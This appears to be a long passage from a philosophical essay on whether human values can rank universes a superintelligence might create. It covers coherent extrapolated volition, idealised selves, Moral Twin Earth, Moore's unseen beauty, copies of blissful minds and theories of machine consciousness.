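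Yudkowsky also wanted it to be much easier for our distant future selves to forbid something than to require it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. He thought that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not making them fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

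So the proposal allows for questions on which humanity has no common volition. Yudkowsky designed it to guide an AI's actions, but if we use it to judge finished universes, we get a verdict on some and not on others. The paperclip universe is an easy case, because Yudkowsky is confident that Fred would not want an AI to turn a solar system into paperclips, even if Fred does not know what either of them is. The alien civilisation is harder, because even after long reflection, people might disagree about whether ten thousand years of work on a sun's magnetic field is magnificent or a sad waste of a star.

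The result may also depend on which definition of volition the process starts with. Yudkowsky wants the first definition to be good enough to use in working out a better one, which could then replace it. He says that different satisfactory starting definitions might all lead to much the same final one, or might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standard. He left this question open in 2004, and nobody has been able to test it since.

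*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to catch game and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders how a mathematical game played on a huge grid will end. If education turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, we could say either that it had shown him what he really wanted or that it had given him new wants. Only the first description fits Fred, because he wanted the diamond all along.

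### Which idealised self counts

Carlsmith examines this problem for a single person in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He discusses the view that something is valuable relative to you if, and because, you would value it after some process of idealisation. He was drawn to this view himself.

The process of idealisation hardly matters for some imaginary machines. If programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular place in a machine's code, we can give the machine more knowledge and intelligence while holding that goal fixed. Humans have no separate place for goals, and our beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to turn all of this into a consistent set of values. We can't choose the process by checking that it preserves our values, because on this view our values are whatever it produces.

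Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in very complex patterns. Galaxy Joe says this is "kind of like happiness" and compares it to abstract jazz, though he says the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By stipulation, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He wants to know whether that process would improve his judgement or replace him with someone else.

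The same doubt arises if a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this can predict that if she read it, she would be glad she had. But she can still regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing, and she cannot conclude from her prediction whether her idealised self should have read it.

One way to choose a process is to require full information, which corrects factual mistakes such as a man's devotion to a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. But people also have conflicts that facts don't resolve, such as how far to trust a strong intuition over a simple principle. The order in which someone learns the facts might also matter, so two versions of her could want different things even after learning everything.

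We could instead let each person's present attitudes choose the process, but people are often as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and some would choose a process that locked in their current errors. Letting their idealised attitudes choose is circular, since we need a process to find those attitudes. It also isn't enough that you would approve of the process afterwards, since someone who could brainwash you into maximising paperclips could presumably also make you grateful for it. If Carlsmith settles on ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and check one another's steps, he can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

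A few open questions would be enough to give one person many possible idealised selves who judge differently. Suppose that, even with full information, ten yes-or-no questions remain open for her, such as whether a second copy of a happy life adds as much value as the first. If every combination of answers is consistent, she has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible idealised selves, and her values determine how good a universe is only where those selves agree.

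Carlsmith accepts that his idealised selves might agree a great deal, since many different processes might lead to roughly the same result. Some vagueness is also harmless, since there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person needs not to be bald. He doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as possible. He also thinks it could be reasonable to prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create today without further thought.

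The comparison with baldness is reassuring only if borderline cases are rare. Most people we meet are clearly bald or clearly not. But a superintelligence would choose from a vast range of possible universes, and it has no reason to avoid the ones on which our idealised selves disagree. Carlsmith concludes that people can't leave all such questions to a hypothetical self and have to decide some of them. If he is right, someone who declares the universe of blissful minds good may be partly deciding what to value, and she could have decided differently without any error.

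### Strange values without a mistake

Ruling out irrational values might narrow the range of values to consider, but even values that seem clearly irrational have defenders. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and Street defended a version of him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The paper's subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents with very odd values who make no mistake by their own standards.

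According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, Street separates two versions of the man. The first, whom Petersen discussed, regrets his choice when Tuesday comes. The second, whom she calls Indy, has the same preferences all week. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is calmly detached from it, like a monk walking on hot coals. Once we picture him in detail, he seems less obviously irrational.

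The post replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preference may therefore respond to how the pain feels and not to the date. To test this, the post has him choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, in a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he picks the Wednesday, he cares about suffering like the rest of us, but if he picks the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

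This is a good objection to Indy as an example, but it doesn't identify the mistake in choosing the Tuesday. The man knows how much it will hurt, and his preferences are consistent. We find his choice crazy, and a moral realist can say that he has missed a reason that applies to everyone, but someone who thinks value depends on idealised attitudes can't. Carlsmith grants that anyone who holds this second view has to accept that at least some coherent eccentrics are possible, and his candidates include agents who want to maximise suffering.

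A paperclip maximiser could be another of Street's eccentrics. Its goal would then not be a mistake by its own standards, but we can still judge its universe by ours. Similarly, Indy's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays gives nobody else a reason to book painful operations for those days. Such eccentrics threaten the human verdict only if humans could become like them through a process of reflection that we would have to respect.

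### When the machine has its own word for "good"

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a different problem in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. Its inhabitants call that liquid "water", and most philosophers agree that their word means something different from ours.

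On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. Suppose that our use of the words depends on the consequences of actions, while theirs depends on whether actions follow certain rules. Some moral realists held that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use, which implies that the two peoples are talking about different things and don't contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons thought this implication was plainly wrong, because if we say that breaking a promise was right and they say it was not, we seem to disagree.

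In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks what follows if a community uses a word, "ought*", that has the same role in guiding action as our "ought" but applies to different actions. Tristram McPherson, in his review of the book, explains the difficulty through a character called Bad Guy. We tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done something, and he correctly answers that he did what he ought* to have done. For every criticism we make with our concepts, he can make a matching one with his.

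The theorem-proving machine could be in Bad Guy's position. Suppose it has a concept, good*, that settles what it does just as thoughts about what is good settle what we do, and that applies to proofs whether or not anyone enjoys them. If we say that the machine's universe is not good and it replies that its universe is good*, both statements may be true.

Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, says that this need not be a problem for every realist. There may be objective facts about what is good and equally objective facts about what is good*. It is a problem for what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favors some ways of acting over others. An ardent realist wants to say that our concept is the better one to live by. But "better" is one of our words, and the machine can say that its own concept is better*.

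The ardent realist could answer that any concept with that role in guiding action must refer to the same property. The machine would then be talking about goodness too, so if we disagreed, one of us would be wrong. Eklund finds it mysterious how a concept's effect on behaviour could fix what it refers to. Even if it did, a machine might guide itself by concepts that don't correspond to any of ours, and we would face much the same choice between two systems. McPherson, however, argues in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that the ardent realist can meet Eklund's main challenge without any special theory of reference. In his review, he also complains that Eklund spends only one paragraph on the idea that our concepts might be privileged because they pick out genuinely normative properties.

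Eklund suspects that there may be no further question about whose concepts are right. In any case, not every rival concept should bother us. In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) invents one that matches "ought" except that it never applies to helping someone across the street on a Thursday. Learning of this concept would not make anyone hesitate to help on Thursdays.

Eklund's puzzle gives the sceptic less support than it first seems to. If our word "good" is definite enough to apply to the theorem-provers, it remains true that their universe is not good. The puzzle does cast doubt on the hope that a superintelligence could settle the matter for us. If a machine reported that a universe of theorems was good, we would have to find out whether it was using our concept or its own, good*, because being right about good* would not make it an authority on good.

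### Williams on the human prejudice

A sceptic might call the human verdict a mere local prejudice. Bernard Williams answered a similar charge in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He rejected the comparison some philosophers make between racism and a special concern for human beings. He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which human life could be either important or unimportant. When we say that human beings matter, we mean that they matter to us, which does not require them to matter from any cosmic point of view.

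Williams imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who come to Earth and conclude that the world would be better if they managed humans or even removed them. He thought that a person who heard their case could properly ask which side he was on. Williams's broader point is hard to escape, even for those who don't share this loyalty to humans. Anyone who asks us to set aside the human standpoint and judge fairly between ourselves and a superintelligence is appealing to fairness, which is something humans care about.

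Yudkowsky made a related point in 2004, when he denied that the things we care about are worth less because our caring comes from human brains.

Williams's view does not require a narrow standpoint either. He accepted that people can and should care about other animals, but he thought this concern has to grow out of our understanding of ourselves. A human cosmopolitan moved by the grief of the magnetic artists is judging from a human standpoint just as much as someone unmoved by it.

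Williams therefore gives a good answer to anyone who thinks human standards are illegitimate, but a weaker one to Carlsmith. A person may be entitled to judge as a human and still find that human values support several different verdicts.

### Three judges and four universes

To see how far human standards can still give a verdict, suppose that three people reflect for a long time, end up with different theories of value, and then judge the four test cases. Each universe uses the same amount of matter and energy and lasts equally long, and the judges consider it from the moment the machine finishes building it. An empty universe scores zero. The theorem-proving machine still exists, but the machines that built the other three universes are gone. The aliens have more pleasure than suffering, satisfy more of their preferences than they frustrate, and have real friendships and achievements.

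- The hedonist adds up pleasure and subtracts suffering. Every copy of a mind counts in full, and the blissful minds produce more pleasure than the aliens do.
- The pluralist values pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, but only in the lives of conscious beings. Exact repetition adds almost nothing.
- The believer in satisfied preferences adds up the preferences that are satisfied and subtracts those that are frustrated. The holder need not be conscious but must still exist, and each holder gets the same weight. The blissful minds feel pleasure but have no preferences.

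| Universe | Hedonist | Pluralist | Believer in satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Joint last (no pleasure) | Joint last (no conscious lives) | Joint last (no preferences) |
| Identical blissful minds | First (most pleasure) | Second (pleasure, but endlessly repeated) | Joint last (no preferences) |
| Theorem-provers | Joint last (no pleasure) | Joint last (no conscious lives) | Second (one satisfied machine) |
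| Alien civilisation | Second (much pleasure, some suffering) | First (many goods and great variety) | First (many satisfied beings) |

The four universes form six pairs. All three judges prefer the alien civilisation to both the paperclips and the theorem-provers. None of them ranks the paperclips above any other universe, but the third judge has no preference between paperclips and blissful minds, and the other two have no preference between paperclips and theorem-provers.

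The judges contradict one another on the other two pairs. The hedonist prefers the blissful minds to the aliens, but the other two disagree. The hedonist and the pluralist prefer the blissful minds to the theorem-provers, but the third judge disagrees.

Someone who could not choose between the three theories could still rank some of the outcomes. She could say that a machine that made the alien civilisation had done better than one that made paperclips, but not whether it had done better than one that made the blissful minds. She could not conclude that the two were equally good either. If they were, making the aliens slightly happier would make their civilisation the better outcome. But the hedonist would still prefer the blissful minds, so the disagreement would remain.

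Part of the disagreement is about the facts of the case. If each blissful mind wanted its pleasure and got it, the third judge would see an immense number of satisfied preferences and might rank that universe first. All three judges would then prefer the blissful minds to both the paperclips and the theorem-provers, so they would agree on four pairs instead of two. Moral reflection can't tell us whether the minds want their pleasure, so we would need to know more about them.

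Other assumptions involve unstated value judgements. The third judge gives the theorem-proving machine the same weight as a single alien. If she weighted each preference by the resources devoted to satisfying it, one machine the size of many galaxies might outweigh a whole civilisation, in which case the judges would no longer all prefer the aliens to the theorem-provers.

The choice of judges matters even more. A negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering, would put the alien civilisation last, because its members grieve and nobody in the other three universes suffers. If she joined the original panel, there would be no pair of universes in which all four judges strictly preferred the same one. They would agree only that the paperclips are no better than the blissful minds or the theorem-provers. If one of Street's eccentrics who loved paperclips joined too, the judges would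 no longer agree even on that.

Showing that strange values can be coherent is therefore not enough to make the sceptic's case, because the judges who matter are those whom actual humans could become through reflection we would trust. If these judges include negative utilitarians, as they probably do, human standards rank far fewer universes than most people assume. To show that human standards give no verdict at all, the sceptic would have to argue that trustworthy reflection could lead humans to almost any values, even to valuing paperclips.

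## Whether a universe without experience can be valuable

Two of the three imaginary judges, the hedonist and the pluralist, rated the unconscious theorem-provers no higher than the paperclips because nobody in that universe feels anything. If they are right, a superintelligence could fill the universe with astonishing things and still produce nothing of value, unless some of those things were conscious. Otherwise, a universe might be worth having even if nobody ever experienced any of it. Philosophers were debating this question long before people began to worry about AI.

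### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that nothing is good except in relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that although we call a landscape beautiful, nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human could contemplate. He expected people who saw the alternatives clearly to agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they make human lives happier or more excellent, though he knew that an artist may work without thinking of an audience and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who possesses it.

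G. E. Moore quoted this passage and rejected it in "Hedonism", a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks us to imagine a world as beautiful as we can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest possible world, a heap of filth containing everything we find most disgusting. He also asks us to suppose that no human being has ever seen or ever could see either world. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world exist. He adds that if we could do no greater good, it would be our duty to produce it.

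Moore grants that in any real choice some effects on conscious beings would matter more than beauty, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But he argues that if unseen beauty is better than unseen ugliness in even one imaginable case, then beauty adds value to the world just by existing, and Sidgwick's principle is false.

Moore never claimed that unseen beauty adds much value. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he says that by far the most valuable things we know are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Even a small value could matter on the scale of the universe, though. Suppose that a galaxy of unseen beauty is worth a millionth as much as a galaxy of flourishing lives, and that value simply adds up. Twenty billion beautiful, empty galaxies would then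 be worth as much as 20,000 galaxies of flourishing lives.

However, Moore compares a beautiful world with a filthy one, not with an empty universe. Someone might prefer the beautiful world only because the filthy one seems worse than nothing. To show that unseen beauty is good, Moore would need people to prefer the beautiful world to an empty universe, and that preference is harder to feel sure about.

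Another difficulty is that nobody can consider an unseen sunset without picturing it, so the reader may be responding to the imagined view. May, in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, points out, much as Williams did, that we ask all such questions from a human viewpoint. But that doesn't tell us whether we like the world itself or our imagined experience of it.

Moore later changed his mind, writing in *Ethics* (1912) that nothing seemed to be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he believed goodness is simple and can't be analysed in non-moral terms. He therefore had no definition to apply and could only consider the case again, and his second judgment was closer to Sidgwick's.

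### The last man

Environmental philosophers later took up the example in another form. Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, argued that ethics should recognise value in non-human things, including some that feel nothing. His main example was the last man. In the version in The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment: the last man on earth*, the last human being knows that the species will die with him and spends his remaining time painlessly and efficiently killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. He seems to be doing something wrong, although no other person is left to harm. Lamb, in *The Last Man*, finds one striking precedent for the example but thinks it fair to credit Routley with introducing it to modern readers.

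We may condemn the man for reasons that have nothing to do with whether a world without experience is worth keeping. He kills animals, and even a painless death deprives an animal of whatever pleasure it had ahead of it. We may also be condemning his character. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, who wrote his own version of the case, observed that anyone who destroyed a whole world for no reason would have to be an arrogant and self-important jerk.

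Researchers have put several versions of the case to ordinary people. In the largest of these experiments, *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings* (2022), Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco questioned 1,508 people chosen to match the population of Singapore. In their story, a war kills every human but one. Before dying, the survivor sets a device that destroys all life on Earth a thousand months later. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that this was morally wrong averaged about 5.4. Describing humans as dependent on nature made no significant difference. Of the six attitudes measured, the belief that sentient beings are valuable in themselves best predicted condemnation. Many participants may therefore have been thinking of the animals.

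*The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* (Bastian, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) came closer to asking about lifeless things. The researchers told 102 people that the last man was about to leave for another planet and had decided to destroy many of the things that remained. Participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy 22 of these, which were matched in pairs such as an original Picasso and a print, or an antique table and a new one. On a scale from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 7 ("very wrong"), the things that people tend to value for their own sake averaged 4.64, and their more replaceable counterparts averaged 3.06.

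The gap of 1.58 points suggests that people care about some objects even when no humans are left to miss them. But the list that scored 3.06 includes things like a new table, a roll of banknotes and a coal mine, which are of no use to anyone on an abandoned planet. If people think it is somewhat wrong to smash a new table there, they are probably objecting partly to the smashing. The scenario also contains some experience, since the man himself survives and the first list included a sea turtle and a diverse ecosystem. In a separate study with the same objects and no last man, the averages were 5.79 and 3.64. The participants were different people, so the comparison is rough, but much of the wrong in destroying a treasure seems to depend on there being somebody to lose it.

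### A flower that nobody will see

No one seems to have surveyed people about Moore's two worlds. The closest thing to a test is Doran's experiment in *Aesthetic Animism*. He showed 270 Americans pictures of either beautiful or ugly plants, and had each person choose the most beautiful or the ugliest, dwell on it, and describe what they felt. He also asked how much pain the plant would have felt when locusts ate it.

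Doran then told participants about Fred, who is testing a protective forcefield when an explosion destroys all life in the universe except Fred and the plant they had chosen. In despair and anger, Fred pulls up the plant and shreds it. He will soon die, and after that no living thing could ever eat the plant, look at it or even imagine it. Participants judged whether Fred had done something wrong. Doran gave Fred an understandable motive so that participants would be less tempted to condemn his character, and left no animals for him to kill.

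Among people who saw a beautiful plant, those who were more moved by its beauty, feeling such things as tenderness, inspiration and a sense of unity with the plant, judged Fred more harshly. Simple pleasure in looking at it had no such effect. Being moved also made people more inclined to think that the plant could feel pain, and this belief made Fred's act seem worse to them. Being moved had encouraged the same belief in an earlier experiment with 302 people.

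Doran concludes that beauty leads us to see a feeling creature where there is none. If so, Moore's readers may have rejected Sidgwick's principle only because they unconsciously imagined some experience in the beautiful world. That would be a serious problem for Moore, but the results only partly support Doran's conclusion. The effect of beauty through being moved, without any reported belief that the plant feels pain, was about three times as large as the effect that included this belief (0.73 against 0.25). Doran suggests that some people saw the plant as sentient but were unwilling to say so, or that being moved by a thing makes it seem good or purposeful. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. It also used living plants, while Moore's world contains mountains and stars.

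The experiments therefore give Moore weak support. Many people dislike destruction even when it harms nobody. But their dislike seems to come from thinking about the animals, the destroyer and perhaps a life they imagine in the thing destroyed, and a universe of unconscious machines has none of these.

### Proofs that nobody reads and patterns that nobody sees

Sidgwick thought that knowledge can exist only in minds. If he was right, and a mind must be conscious, the great theorem-proving computer knows nothing. It holds an enormous store of symbols, which will never become knowledge because nobody will read them.

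Someone who sides with the Moore of 1903 could reply that a theorem can be beautiful even though it has no look or sound. But it's hard to say what beauty the machine adds. There was no largest prime number even before Euclid proved it, so if the beauty belongs to that truth, it was there before the machine. If the beauty belongs to the physical record, it must lie in patterns of electric charge, which look much the same whether they store an elegant proof or a telephone directory. The machine does make the proofs available to any mathematician who might arrive one day. That could be quite valuable if there were a chance of one arriving, but the test case assumes that none ever will.

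Some theories that place value outside experience don't rely on beauty. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys theories on which natural and artificial things might be valuable for their own sake. If achievement is one such value, the machine has a better claim to have produced something valuable, because the proofs are difficult and it found them. It is unclear whether the machine can achieve anything without caring about success, and people who picture a patient mathematician inside the computer may be making the mistake Doran describes.

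Suppose a superintelligence that has no experiences arranges the galaxies into patterns of light on aesthetic grounds, and destroys everyone who could have seen them. This resembles Moore's beautiful world, except that Moore told his readers to fill theirs with whatever they most admired, while the superintelligence would follow its own taste. Humans notice harmonies of colour and shape partly because of how our perception groups things, and a machine might group them differently, so the patterns it prefers might look like random noise to us.

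A universe without experience could still be beautiful if there is one standard of beauty for all minds, which is what Sidgwick thought people usually mean when they call beauty objective. But when Cova et al. surveyed over 2,000 people in 19 countries, most did not treat their aesthetic judgements as valid for everyone. They could be wrong, since a survey can't establish whether such a standard exists. But anyone who agrees with them can say only that an arrangement would please certain viewers, and it is hard to see what value the arrangement would have if there will never be any viewers.

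Tegmark sided with Sidgwick in his later book *Life 3.0* (2017), arguing that without consciousness there could be no happiness, goodness, beauty, meaning or purpose, and the universe would be just a waste of space. Happiness certainly requires someone to feel it, but Moore would have denied that beauty requires an observer. He could still have agreed that a universe of unseen beauty would be a waste, because its matter could have supported people who enjoy such beauty, though even a wasted universe may be better than nothing.

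### Whether a second identical mind adds anything

Experience alone does not make a universe good, since a universe of agony also contains experience. A universe of identical blissful minds is a harder case, because people disagree about whether a second such mind adds any value beyond the first.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers the prior question of whether two brains in exactly the same state, going through exactly the same processes, have two experiences or only one. He argues for two. He thinks this is more than a choice of words, because it affects what we may do. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If the copy would not add to the amount of painful experience, there would seem to be no moral objection to making it.

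The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has written about repetition in an infinite universe. If space is infinite and matter is spread through it with enough variety, every finite arrangement probably recurs endlessly, including you and everyone you know. If identical experiences counted only once, rescuing a child from a fire would make no difference to which experiences the universe contains, because the child would have exact duplicates elsewhere, some of whom escaped and some of whom did not. That seems absurd, which is a strong reason to count each copy separately.

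Adding up all the copies leads to a different problem. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy lives, one more leaves the total infinite. A person who wants her actions to matter can instead judge them by the difference they make in the region she can affect, where a second blissful mind is an addition however many others exist elsewhere.

*Quantity of experience* also argues that computations that run on unreliable parts, or do some of their work in parallel, can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. A superintelligence that wanted as many blissful minds as possible would need a rule for counting such cases. If it counted a computer with every circuit doubled as two minds, it might use its resources to double circuits.

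Once we know how many experiences there are, we still have to decide what each one is worth. A hedonist gives every copy of an experience full value, so a nonillion copies (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) are worth a nonillion times as much as one. MacAskill, who values variety, would give later copies less, and the total depends heavily on how much less. If the second copy adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the nonillion copies are together worth only about 70 times as much as the first. If each copy adds 99% as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 100 times the value of the first, however many copies there are.

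Few people would apply the same discount to suffering. Knowing that a trillion others are in exactly the same state doesn't console someone in agony, and each additional victim seems to make things just as much worse as the last. But if repeated pleasure loses value and repeated pain does not, a small amount of pain in each blissful mind could make the universe bad overall. Suppose each mind feels a thousand units of pleasure and one unit of pain. If every copy counts in full, the universe is extremely good. If we discount only the pleasure, by either rule above, the nonillion units of pain far outweigh everything else.

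One way to reduce the conflict is to separate what is good for the minds from what makes the universe good. The billionth copy of a mind enjoys its moment as much as the first did, and is no worse off for being a copy. A person can accept this and still think the universe would have been better with a billion different lives in it. Someone who thinks a universe's value is just the sum of what is good for its inhabitants can't make this reply, because on that view the repetition doesn't matter.

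### Which machines would feel anything

We know who feels what in the test cases, but a visitor to a real machine civilisation would have to find out, and nobody knows how. Barnett saw little reason to think that alignment makes an AI more likely to be conscious, but that leaves open how likely an aligned or unaligned AI is to feel anything.

Scientists disagree about what makes a system conscious. According to global workspace theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. A computer could in principle be organised to do the same. Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of causes and effects within a system, and it implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. If the inhabitants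 of the alien civilisation were software on ordinary computers, their griefs and friendships might involve real feeling according to global workspace theory, but integrated information theory implies that their universe would contain about as little feeling as the paperclips.

Experiments on humans have not settled the matter. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories, published a test of them in *Nature*. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images, and some of the results went against important predictions of each theory.

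In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues suggested a way to assess whether AI systems are conscious without first choosing a theory of consciousness. They look in AI systems for features that various scientific theories associate with consciousness. A system with many of these features is a stronger candidate than a system with few. This is a sensible approach under uncertainty, but the list of features can be no better than the theories behind it, and no number of indicators in a machine will persuade people who think that consciousness requires a living body.

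Asking a language model whether it has feelings is not much help either, because it learns from human writing how people talk about theirs. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested one kind of self-report in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). He inserted the pattern of activity that represents some concept into a model while it was running, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, so at least some of what these models report about themselves depends on what is happening inside them. That still falls well short of feeling, since a laptop can accurately report its battery charge and few people think it feels anything.

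In July 2026 a paper on *Transformer Circuits*, where Anthropic publishes research on the inner workings of language models, discussed signs of a global workspace. This kind of evidence is about how a model organises information and which of its processes can use it. To infer experience from it, we have to assume that global workspace theory is true and that broadcasting information is what matters, rather than some further feature of brains. Someone who holds integrated information theory could accept every measurement and still conclude that the model feels almost nothing.

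Even if we knew whether today's models are conscious, we would know little about whether a universe rebuilt by a superintelligence would contain experience. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence could do its work without consciousness. It could also redesign itself many times, or run conscious simulations for its own purposes, and some of the simulated minds might suffer.

### What a theory of consciousness would leave open

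A correct theory of consciousness would let us identify which arrangements contain experience and perhaps how much. It could settle a dispute between two hedonists who disagree only about whether the software aliens feel pleasure. But it couldn't settle the dispute between Sidgwick and the younger Moore, who could agree that a beautiful universe contained no experience and still disagree about whether it was better than nothing. We might also be able to use the theory to count the blissful minds exactly and still not know how much the billionth one is worth.

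For most of the universes a superintelligence might build, the lack of a theory of consciousness probably matters more than whether Sidgwick was right. Suppose a machine civilisation would be worth 80 if its members were conscious, on a scale where a human future scores 100, and the chance they are conscious is 10%. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick that it would be worth nothing without experience gives it an expected value of 8. Someone who thinks it would still be worth 1 gives it 8.9. If a better theory raised the chance of consciousness to 50%, their estimates would rise to 40 and 40.5. But the theorem-provers in the test case feel nothing by definition, so their value depends entirely on whether Sidgwick was right.

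## Whether we must understand a preference to judge what it produces

A visitor to the alien civilisation could know what everyone there felt and still not understand why anyone would spend ten thousand years adjusting a sun's magnetic field. That ignorance might disqualify the visitor from judging the project. It might instead count against the project, since some philosophers think nobody can really want a thing without seeing something intelligibly good about it.

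### The saucer of mud

G. E. M. Anscombe defended a version of this view in *Intention* (1957). She imagines someone who announces that he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he says he just wants it. They will try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps mud is a symbol for him, or he enjoys it, or he would like to have something of his own. Any of these answers would make sense of the want. If he rejects them all, we no longer know what he means by "want".

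*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe as saying that a person must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good". That good must be one of the real forms of good, but he can be wrong in thinking that the object has it. A woman who treasures a ring because it was her grandmother's makes sense even if the ring never belonged to her grandmother. Anscombe's condition also allows some terrible aims. Milton's Satan could explain "Evil be thou my good", which sounds like nonsense, by saying that defying God keeps his will free, and freedom is a good we recognise.

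On this view, either a paperclip maximiser sees something good in paperclips, which it could in principle explain, or it doesn't want them in the full sense. Such an explanation could greatly change how we judge the paperclips. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* suggests that if every paperclip were unique and stood for some moment or idea in its collector's life, the collection would seem interesting and even spiritual. The commenter expects to find some familiar values in anything an AI considered amazing, even if the rest was incomprehensible, much as someone who dislikes death metal can respect the artistry.

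However, death metal is made by musicians with human ears and human friends. The improved paperclips also change the example, because the commenter has given the machine a human reason for collecting them, which an ordinary paperclip maximiser lacks.

### The man who turns on radios

In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news, or to break the silence. Quinn argues that this disposition gives the man no reason, not even a weak one, to turn on a radio. It explains why he turns radios on but doesn't make doing so worthwhile. If silent radios made him anxious, he would have a reason to turn them on, but that reason would be to relieve his anxiety.

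Many philosophers would still say that he wants the radios on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In its usual form, the theory holds that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Pineda-Oliva supports a view of this kind in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*. One difficulty is that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way because of that belief, even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

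The rival theory, on which to desire something is to see it as good, has trouble explaining animal desires. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they probably don't represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without a concept of goodness, perhaps machines can too. In any case, a machine that reliably steers galaxies towards paperclips will produce paperclips whether or not it counts as wanting them.

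Quinn's example matters more to people who think that satisfying preferences is valuable in itself. The imaginary judge who counted satisfied preferences gave the unconscious theorem-proving machine as much weight as a single alien. If the machine is like the man with the radios, it is hard to see why carrying out its disposition should count for anything. The judge could reply that every chain of reasons ends somewhere, since a person who likes oranges can't say why their taste is worth having. But a person who says that oranges taste good has already named something good about them, and the man can't name anything comparable about radios.

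Neither Anscombe nor Quinn shows that we must understand a preference before we can judge its results. A universe full of agony is bad whatever its maker was trying to do, and a visitor could see that two aliens were kind to each other without knowing what their civilisation was for. Understanding matters more for goods that depend on a purpose, such as achievement. The magnetic artists could tell a visitor what counts as success and how often people fail, but it is harder to take their word that success is worth ten thousand years.

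### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a stranger whose language nobody else knows. What people do depends on both their beliefs and their desires, so the same behaviour fits many explanations. A man who drinks a glass of bleach may want to die, or he may be thirsty and think it is water. Davidson argued that to choose between such explanations, an interpreter has to assume that the stranger mostly believes what is true and mostly wants what is worth wanting, by the interpreter's own standards. This is the principle of charity. Unless we find a good deal of agreement with a creature, we have no grounds for crediting it with beliefs or values, so we can't say that we disagree with it.

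This might mean that wholly alien values are impossible, or only that we could never recognise them. Davidson leaned towards the stronger conclusion, arguing in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we can make no sense of a language we could never translate. Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who could not understand the theory of relativity because their minds never develop beyond the age of nine. A philosopher among them who followed Davidson's reasoning would wrongly conclude that no thoughts are beyond their reach. Adult humans could be in the same position relative to a superintelligence.

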